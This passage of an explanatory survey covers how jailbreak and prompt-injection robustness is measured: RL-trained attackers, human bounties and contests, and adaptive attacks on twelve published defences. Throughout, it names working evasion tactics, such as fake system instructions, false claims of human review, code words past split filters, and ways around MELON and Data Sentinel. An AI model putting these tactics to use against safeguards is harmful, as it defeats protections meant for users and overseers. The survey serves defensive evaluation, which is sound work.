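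In the other GRPO study of June 2026, *CHASE* by Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), the attacker sees only the original request and rewrites it once. Its reward multiplies a score for getting past the target's refusal by a score for whether the answer still serves the original request. If the scores were added instead, the attacker could get half the reward by making the request innocent. The attacker received no examples of jailbreaks. The researchers then trained a model to refuse its prompts and tested that model against five other attack methods on two sets of requests. Average harm scores fell by 43.2%, so the attacker had evidently found weaknesses that some of those methods also use. Scores fell by a smaller 20% to 28% against PAIR, which adapts to refusals. On one of the two sets, the harm score for requests translated into less common languages rose slightly, from 0.040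 to 0.115.

### Settling on one trick

The basic reward doesn't favour finding a second trick once the first one works. The formula for useful groups implies that an attacker whose trick succeeds 99% of the time gets a mixed group of eight only about 8% of the time, so learning nearly stops. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. RL-Hammer often settled on a fixed opening and closing sentence that it wrapped around any goal, and Wen and colleagues remark that these two sentences could be used without the attacker.

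OpenAI researchers tried to prevent this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They split the problem in two. First, a language model wrote thousands of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. Then the attacker learned to achieve these goals, making several attempts at each while seeing its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, part of its reward was

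R_div = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

The researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to measure how similar attacks were. Two attacks on the same goal resemble each other because they share a topic, so the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that encoded the goal, leaving mostly style and tactics. They multiplied the reward for novelty by the reward for success, so that the attacker gained nothing from prompts that were novel but useless.

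The target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the jailbreak test, a general moderation filter classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and the researchers separately checked whether the answer achieved the specific goal.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Diversity of style | Specific goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Separate reward for each goal | 89% | 0.31 | 15% |
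| Several attempts, style reward added | 79% | 0.48 | 3% |

The style reward made the attacks much more varied but lowered their success rate by 17 points compared with plain training. The last column shows that plain reinforcement learning drew something unsafe from the target almost every time, but never the output specified in the goal. The more elaborate methods did better, but even they mostly learned to satisfy the moderation filter regardless of the goal. Results also varied widely between training runs.

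Attackers can easily exploit rewards for diversity. When Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for prompts that shared few words, it varied capital letters and phrasing. When they rewarded differences in meaning, it put an irrelevant question in front of the same attack. Measured diversity rose both times, but the attack stayed essentially the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable wording, much like PISmith's. Their attacker had been using thrillers as a pretext for its requests, and it added documentaries and training courses, which are the same kind of fictional or professional pretext. Its success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that a useful reward would have to measure differences in strategy rather than in wording.

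### Why a high success rate can still be a loose bound

Suppose attacker A has one trick that always works on 80% of the requests and never on the rest. Attacker B has five tricks that each work on a random half of the requests. With one attempt per request, A succeeds on 80% and B on 50%. With five attempts, A still succeeds on 80%, while B can try all its tricks and succeed on about 97%. B therefore gives the tighter bound, although a comparison of single attempts would favor A.

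Slingshot's results closely resemble attacker A's. If each attempt had a 67% chance on every task, ten attempts would almost never fail, but the reported success rate within ten attempts was only 80.4%. Since the tasks Slingshot solved took 1.3 attempts on average, it must have solved about 33 of the 41 tasks easily and the remaining eight or so hardly ever, if at all. Yet the researchers had picked only tasks on which the untrained model had succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. If those selection runs used the same Operator, Slingshot was stronger overall but had lost the ability to solve some tasks that the untrained model could solve.

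A tester can recover part of this loss by training several attackers. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer settled on different tricks when training started from different random seeds. Counting the attack on each request as successful if any run succeeds tightens the bound, and including the untrained attacker's successes takes little extra effort.

### New targets

A trained attacker can write a prompt for a new request immediately, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient and TAP have to search again. However, it may not work as well against a new target model. Wen and colleagues trained a separate RL-Hammer attacker against each of several models, always including Llama 3.1 8B as an easier second target, and tested each attacker on the other models. They also trained the attacker in the GPT-5 row on GPT-5-mini.

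| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 0% | 8% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

Every attacker did best on the model it had trained against. Attackers trained on other models broke GPT-5 at most 1% of the time, although GPT-5 was vulnerable in at least 72% of cases. A low success rate is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe if the attacker was trained on a different model.

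Slingshot's transfer to other models was just as uneven. It succeeded on 57.8% of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the untrained model, given a plain description of the goal, succeeded on 40.7% against Gemini, so training added only 15.3 percentage points there. Against GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, Slingshot succeeded 1% of the time or less. The untrained attacker did slightly better on all three, so the habit that worked against the Qwen Operator was a handicap against these models.

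The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* transferred more broadly. Against six models it had not been trained against, it succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases. Its success rate on GPT-6-Luna was 47.3%, up from zero before the attacker was trained. Yin, Jin and colleagues suggest that training against stronger targets may force an attacker to learn more general methods, though they didn't test this directly.

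Even an attacker that transfers only partially to a new model is a useful starting point for further training. The same attacker broke Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 in 35.5% of cases, and more training against that model raised the rate to 82.3%. The retrained attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

Training from scratch takes far more queries. With the RL-Hammer settings listed in *Heads of Security* (2026), one run has 1,240 steps of 80 attacks each, or about 99,000 attacks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) also trained a new RL-Hammer attacker for each target, using five GPUs for 20 passes through the training data. A developer can easily do this when testing its own model. An outsider has to send all the attacks to a company's servers, and Wen and colleagues warn that the company may notice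 and close the account before the attacker has learned anything.

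## Skilled human red-teamers

People need far fewer attempts than an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 900 each, and broke all 22 models they attacked. Results like this depend on who takes part, what they know about the defences, what they can earn and how long they have. The organisers choose all of these, much as a tester chooses the settings of a search program.

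### How organisers recruit, inform and pay

AI developers can hire experts to red-team their models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes private tests that Gray Swan runs for developers. Vetted people who have signed nondisclosure agreements attack the models, sometimes with the guardrails removed. Hired experts can see material that a developer would never publish, but there are few of them, so their range of ideas may be narrow.

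In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders for valid findings. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) compares its top reward of $26,000 with an estimated 50 hours of skilled work, which comes to $520 an hour for a tester who succeeds. A tester with a one-in-ten chance of success can expect an average of $52 an hour, and may reasonably give up on a target that a determined criminal would keep attacking.

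An open contest attracts people whom recruiters might not have picked. For example, the top performer on Gray Swan's original public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The prize rules influence what competitors look for. Competitors do best by reusing one trick everywhere if the rules reward the number of successes, and they have a reason to keep a good trick secret if the rules reward the first success. When competitors share tricks, they explore fewer separate ideas, but each person starts from a better one.

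Government testers get the most inside information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. They received unprotected versions of its models, documents on the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and the exact requests that the safeguards prohibit. They could also see the filters' scores for each attempt, which show whether a blocked attack came close to getting through. The testers found that they could get a message past an early filter by adding a false claim of human review. They also built a jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of patching them.

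Outsiders could have used these attacks too, so they give valid lower bounds for a threat model that includes ordinary users. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

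### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

The best-documented human tests concern Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, one filter reads the user's message, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous subject. They reasoned that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps.

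About 800 people applied. The researchers had a language model grade the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and were blocked by the filters at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the system answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as an unguarded model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

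The red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the system over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that the researchers accepted as universal. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all of their reports.

The participants failed to find a universal jailbreak, but they did get many individual answers. Four reports contained passing answers to the most resistant question, and more than thirty contained passing answers to the easiest. For each of the ten questions, at least one participant got an answer that met the half-detail standard. However, these results partly came from exploiting the grading. Many participants reworded a question until it was harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to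 mention enough of the expected details. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers to be much less useful than their scores implied. Human attackers are usually less likely than trained models to exploit a scorer, but this advantage shrinks when the scorer determines their pay.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. It relied on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the filter itself had worked. This is reasonable for an estimate of the filter's vulnerability, but an estimate for the whole system should include such errors. Anthropic later said it regards jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

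### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so afterward. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, accepts one of the four methods as a universal jailbreak and treats a second as borderline.

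| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 who tried |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours by the 339 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback on answers | One resubmission per report | Live automatic grader |
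| Largest advertised reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None accepted | One |

A developer that had stopped after the bounty could have cited thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, but someone found one within weeks of the paper's publication. More search time probably doesn't explain the discovery, because the later group of 339 people seems to have spent somewhat less time in total than the bounty's 183. Several other things had also changed between the two efforts.

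The challenge's target was probably easier to break than the bounty's prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, far too much for a real product. By the time of the challenge, Anthropic had a version for chemical weapons, the challenge's subject, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the system in the challenge, so we can't be sure it was this version. A jailbreak of a later system also doesn't prove that the prototype had one.

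The feedback was also much better. Anthropic reports that participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading to get past the sixth question, whereas the bounty's rules allowed two. The company points out that a real attacker has no such grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult. But a knowledgeable attacker can recognise many good answers without one.

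But the two results are compatible even if none of these changes mattered. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of about 0.3% per person. If 183 similar people had attacked an equally vulnerable system, the chance that none of them would find one is

(1 − 1/339)^183 ≈ 58%

The bounty selected its participants differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a test with 183 people can easily miss something that only one person in several hundred can find. With no successes among 183 people, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate per person is about 1.6%, a rate that would mean about five successes among 339 people.

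### Why the best result says little about the typical person

Anthropic reports in a footnote that 13,960 people tried the public challenge. About 2.4% of them got past the first question, and 0.03% cleared all eight. The low success rate doesn't matter for an estimate of the worst case, because a single working jailbreak is enough and its finder can share it. But "humans broke the model" can describe a test in which almost every human failed. Comparing one run of a search program with a crowd's best result therefore doesn't show how the program compares with an individual person.

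Total hours can also mislead. Anthropic estimates that the four people who cleared the challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The 339 participants averaged only about 11 hours. If a thousand people each try for three hours, the total is 3,000 hours, but none of them has worked even a tenth as long as the fastest winner. Testers should report how long the most persistent participants worked as well as the total.

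The winners' answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. On the fifth question, for example, they averaged 5.1 points, against 8.6 for the unguarded model and a passing score of 5. Part of the shortfall comes from the rules, under which participants moved on as soon as they passed, so nobody knows how much more detail they could have got.

### The successor systems

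Anthropic kept running bounties as it rebuilt the filters. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published results for four designs, the earliest of which guarded that model, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got at least half the expected detail on more than five of eight questions.

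| Design | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks in the first row got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work as reported by the testers. Bounty hunters could evidently find universal jailbreaks for this kind of system. They exploited the fact that separate filters read the question and the answer, for instance by having the model use harmless code words that made sense only to someone who had read the question. A filter that reads both sides of the exchange makes this harder. Testers found only one jailbreak that got all eight questions answered under that design, and it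 took 100 hours.

The final design first examines the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate filter. The design refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the bounty's null result. The effort was less than half that of either earlier test, enough for only about 17 attempts as long as the 100-hour one. The low rate in the table is based on a single finding. If the final design were as vulnerable as the one before it, we would expect 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 48%. Even at the oldest design's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat the queries as independent, but one person's queries build on each other, which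 makes the comparison even less certain.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rules for the last two designs. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the expected detail, to give people a reason to continue past the halfway mark. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low number of findings somewhat more impressive.

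The second-to-last design is the clearest example of how much the choice of red-teamers matters. In the bounty, nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A null result from a bounty is therefore only weak evidence about what a small, skilled team could do.

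### The 2025 contest on agents

The contest with almost 2,000 participants ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on Gray Swan's public platform. Participants attacked agents that had simulated tools and ran on models whose names the organisers hid. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent rules and the attacker a goal that required the agent to break them. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. New scenarios appeared each week. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to succeed. Automatic judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and participants could appeal to experts from the UK AI Security Institute.

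Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times and broke every model repeatedly on every type of behaviour the contest tested. The average success rate across conversations was 12.7%, but this includes beginners and first attempts, so it is a poor measure of the worst case. Prompt injection worked in 27.1% of conversations, compared with 5.7% for asking the agent directly.

These results differ from those for Constitutional Classifiers because a competitor needed to elicit only one forbidden action to score, whereas a universal jailbreak must work across a set of questions. The agents also had to follow many different rules, while Anthropic's filters cover a few narrow subjects.

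Many of the attacks also worked on models other than their original targets. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks and replayed them unchanged on 19 models. A single query broke between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. The replayed attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Attacks found on the most robust models tended to transfer best. RL-Hammer's attackers often transferred poorly, but they faced different tasks and newer models, so the comparison doesn't show that human attacks transfer better in general.

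Many participants also used the same strategies. The most common included disguising text as new system instructions, imitating the model's own reasoning, and falsely claiming that a new session had begun. One template, with only the goal changed, worked for 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Prizes for the number of successful attacks encourage this reuse, so the 2,000 participants probably tried far fewer than 2,000 separate ideas.

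### What people add

A search program varies only the inputs it was built to vary, while people also examine the rest of the system. Participants in the bounty tried gradual conversations, role-play, text hidden in images and splitting a task into innocent parts, and they also attacked the grading criteria. An attacker that only optimised the wording of a request would not have detected the programming error that let flagged text through.

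A red-teamer with subject knowledge, such as chemistry, can tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, and can spot a useful step in a vague answer and ask about it. They can also supply information the model leaves out. The borderline jailbreak in the public challenge got past the last question only because the participant gave the model parts of the answer. This takes skill, but it also weakens the result, because an attacker who already knows the answer gains less from the model.

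None of these campaigns isolated the human contribution. Some bounty participants used other language models to develop their attacks, and the experts who broke the two-stage design used automated tools. To check for large-scale automation, Sharma and colleagues removed queries sent faster than a person could plausibly write them. This changed their estimate of the total effort by less than 150 hours, so most of the work in that bounty seems to have been manual.

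### Where people fall short

People test prompts more slowly than automated search does. The agent contest drew 1.8 million attempts, about the number of evaluations Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses to produce seven suffixes. A person can't try every small variation of a promising prompt, and loses focus over the dozens of hours that a hard target requires. The weaknesses a crowd finds therefore depend partly on who happened to persist.

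Human tests are also hard to repeat. After a developer changes a defence, a program can start again from the same settings, but people remember what worked last time, and a new group will have different skills. The agent contest had this problem on a small scale. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after competitors had practised on the other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

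In the most dangerous subjects, few people have both the expertise to judge an answer and the skill to break a model. Organisers also can't safely give a crowd the questions that matter most. Sharma and colleagues chose questions that wouldn't reveal hazardous information, and found that success varied greatly between questions. If the steps a real weapon-builder needs are easier to extract than the answers to the test questions, the bound will be too low.

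Fewer people are also now both able and willing to do this work, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn. When Gray Swan opened its platform in September 2024, clever red-teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models are now more robust, and attacking an agent can mean building a web page or a forum post for it to read. A shortage of skilled attackers may therefore partly explain a longer time to the first jailbreak.

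Gray Swan relaunched the platform on 20 October 2026 with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. The relaunch began with a prompt-injection contest, the company's largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios were due each week until 2 November. The rules required a person to direct every agent under test, and barred anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaved.

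## Four kinds of attacker against twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a human red-teaming contest in a single study. They released it in October 2025 and published it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. The study gives strong evidence that all twelve defences they attacked were much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. They also report that people beat a search program, but the evidence for that is thinner.

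### Why they used several attackers

Nasr and colleagues argue that the best attacks in computer security usually come from people who use software as a tool. Automatic search does better only on fairly simple problems, such as cracking passwords. They think language models resemble other software in this respect more than they resemble image classifiers, so a thorough test of a defence should include human attackers.

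For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed and adapted it, rather than trying to invent a new attack or rank the existing ones. This is a sensible way to test a claim of robustness, but it makes the attackers hard to compare, because most of them never faced the same defence.

| Attacker | Defences attacked | Attempts per test case | Information about the defence |
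|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | RPO | Standard Greedy Coordinate Gradient procedure | The target's loss |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 160 | The method section of the defence's paper |
| Evolutionary search | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, Meta-SecAlign, Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor, MELON | Up to 800 | The target's output and any detector's scores |
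| People | The same eight | Up to each participant | None, but they could watch the agent work |

The study reports no defence tested against both reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. Its results allow only two direct comparisons: gradient search with reinforcement learning on RPO, and evolutionary search with human attackers on prompt injection.

### How they ran each attack

The gradient attack was standard Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

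The reinforcement-learning attacker started as a closed model without safety training. Each session had five rounds. In each round, the attacker sent a text to the defended system and read the response and a score, which it could use in writing the next text. The best of the five scores was the session's result. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case and used GRPO to update the attacker's weights across sessions.

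Each defence had its own scoring rule. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the score combined the probability of a chosen harmful text with a rating from the HarmBench classifier. For StruQ, the score was just the probability of the target phrase. The attacker therefore needed the target model's output probabilities, so an outsider who sees only finished text could not have run the attack in this form.

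Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early attempts all got low scores. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. A tester who had stopped early could have concluded that Data Sentinel was robust.

In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new attacks per round, so 800 queries allowed about 100 rounds. The search covered 80 AgentDojo test cases, each pairing a user's task with a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take.

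More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote texts that the software inserted into material the agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The author of the shortest successful text on each challenge won $200, and the top scorer overall won $8,000. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be active.

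### Results by type of defence

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. For defences tested on AgentDojo, it also shows how often the benchmark's standard planted text succeeded when replayed unchanged. The agents in those tests ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
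| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 96% | Gradient |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | Search |
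| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | Search |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | Search |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | Search |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% | Search |

Prompting defences add text to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting marks the untrusted material so that the model can distinguish that material from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the material. The search got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the request does little to stop this, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of that request.

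RPO uses gradients to find a protective prompt that counters known jailbreaks. The gradient attack succeeded against it 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attacker 98%, a gap too small to show which is better. The 96% result shows that gradient search can still do well when the attacker has the weights, despite its reputation for unreliability.

Training defences change the model's weights. Geisler and colleagues' improved gradient attack succeeded on 23% of requests against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers, whereas the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on all of them. The protected models may have differed, so the attack method may not explain the whole gap. Against StruQ, the attacker usually succeeded by imitating system instructions.

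Meta-SecAlign had the best earlier figures of the three. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that its training reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 14.7% to 1.9%. The evolutionary search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases, compared with 100% against its base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The training prevented very few successes, but it raised the median number of queries before the first one from 14 to 37.

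Chen and colleagues later attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model with a reinforcement-learning attacker of only 1.5 billion parameters and a budget of 260 queries per case, achieving a success rate of 21.88%. Alone, that result would have looked like a substantial weakness, but it is less than a quarter of the evolutionary search's rate.

Filters are separate classifiers meant to detect planted instructions. Many successful attacks looked like routine notes about company policy, which a filter can hardly block without also blocking genuine ones. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but some of that resistance may come from blocking harmless text. An agent with PIGuard completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% for the same agent without a defence.

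*AutoDojo* tested PIGuard with a cheaper attacker, on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. This attacker learned only whether its attempts had succeeded, while the search by Nasr and colleagues also received the filter's confidence score. *AutoDojo*'s attacker raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0%, well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached, though the different underlying models may explain part of the gap.

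The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it flags the text as an attack. Its developers had reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case and made the target model do a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging sentiment. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

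MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with an instruction only to summarise the material it has read. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without any knowledge of this design, because some of its texts happened to work only in the normal run. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The attacker soon wrote texts that told any system producing a summary to ignore the harmful instruction, and the success rate rose to 95%.

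This experiment is one of the study's most informative because it changes only the attacker's knowledge and keeps the attack method and target the same. Given the extra 19 points, testers should assume that an attacker knows the defence. Otherwise, part of the robustness they measure may disappear once someone publishes the design.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted material. Planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would fail on most of the study's test cases. These defences suit only some tasks and reduce what an agent can do, but because they were left out, the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. *AutoDojo* later found that some defences that restrict an agent's actions protect it against adaptive attacks.

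### The effect of the underlying model

The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defence. On GPT-5 Mini without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the search 75%. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 30% and 100%. A defence tested only on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have scored perfectly even if it did nothing.

With defences added, the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% for Spotlighting to 81% for Protect AI. The researchers excluded some attacks that Protect AI made impossible, and results varied a lot between runs, so the filter didn't necessarily help the attacker even though 81% is higher than the 75% without a defence. Because of the variation between runs, small differences between defences also mean little.

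Nasr and colleagues expected several parallel runs to break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate too, but didn't test this. More recent models seem even harder to break. In *AutoPI*, a November 2026 study of prompt injection, none of four adaptive attackers succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios against Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which was trained to resist such attacks. *AutoPI* contrasts this with the rates of 95% or more that Nasr and colleagues reached on several defences, but cautions that the attackers and budgets differ.

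We therefore can't apply the percentages from 2025 to current models. The 6.2% figure also doesn't show that Haiku 5.5 is safe, because GPT-5.6-Luna looked robust too until Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a better attacker.

### People against the search program

The contest and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one human participant succeeded on each scenario.

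Nasr and colleagues call this the fairest comparison they could make, but they acknowledge its main weakness. The search had one run per scenario, while up to about 500 people tried each scenario independently. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed on about 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios are harder and the runs would tend to fail on the same ones. A fair test of the search against a crowd would still need many runs.

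The researchers also report that people needed fewer queries than the program, with the best participant using as few as 50. But this figure leaves out the queries of everyone else who tried the same scenario. If 400 people each made 50 attempts, they would have used 20,000 queries in total, compared with the program's 800. The study doesn't give the actual total.

A comparison with individuals is more informative, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, or about 22 scenarios, compared with 69%, or 20 scenarios, for the search. With so few scenarios, a lead of about two could easily be luck. The other two people did worse than the search. The participants also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

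Some of the rules put the human red-teamers at a disadvantage, and they might have done better under different ones. Nobody told them about the defences, and the prizes rewarded short texts, although longer ones might have worked more reliably. To earn points, they also had to let the agent finish the user's task, whereas the search only had to trigger the harmful action.

The contest shows that the search missed weaknesses in nine of the 29 scenarios, so its lower bound was loose there, but it doesn't show that a typical skilled person is a better attacker than the program. Automated attackers have also improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports one that outperformed human-written attacks on a set of prompt injection tasks, but notes that this doesn't make the attacker better than people in general.

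Outsiders would find the comparison hard to repeat. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of the search because the original code wasn't public. *AutoDojo* calls the study a valuable stress test, but says it is neither reproducible nor scalable because people often helped generate the attacks. This criticism applies less to the evolutionary search, which Nasr and colleagues say tried various strategies without human guidance.

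### Success rates per submission

The study also gives the share of individual contest submissions that succeeded. These figures are much lower, and they are a poor guide to how well a defence works. The appendix compares 30 combinations of a model and a defence with the same model and task undefended. In 17 of the 30, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the share was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it.

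Different people may have worked on the two versions, or people who had found a working text may have kept resubmitting shorter versions to win the prize. Each resubmission that worked would raise the success rate without revealing a new weakness. Either explanation is likelier than so many defences making the agents easier to attack.

Three of the 30 combinations have a success rate of 0.0%, including both versions of GPT-5 protected by Protect AI. This seems to conflict with the statement that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could hide a single success among several thousand submissions. The figures may also exclude attacks that triggered the harmful action but stopped the agent from finishing the user's task, although the main results count those attacks as successes. The study doesn't explain the discrepancy. It also says in one place that people attacked eight defences, but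 in another it describes a contest with five.

### The missing human jailbreaks

The software developer Simon Willison wrote in his November 2025 newsletter, *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), that human red-teamers had defeated all the defences and that gradient methods were the least effective. The experiments do not fully support either claim. The red-teamers attacked only prompt-injection defences, and never attacked RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel. The gradient attack was tested only on RPO, where it came within two points of the reinforcement-learning attacker.

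Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and of these only Circuit Breakers trains the model itself. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign also train the model, but they teach it to ignore planted instructions rather than refuse harmful requests from users. Most of the other defences are prompts or filters placed around an existing model. The study therefore contains very little evidence about how safety-trained models respond to jailbreaks, and none about how people compare with programs at finding jailbreaks.

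The contest also didn't allow conversations with the agent. Each attempt was a single text planted where the agent would read it. Participants could learn from one attempt to the next, but they couldn't reply to the agent, build on a partial answer or approach a request gradually, so their advantage in this contest didn't come from long conversations.

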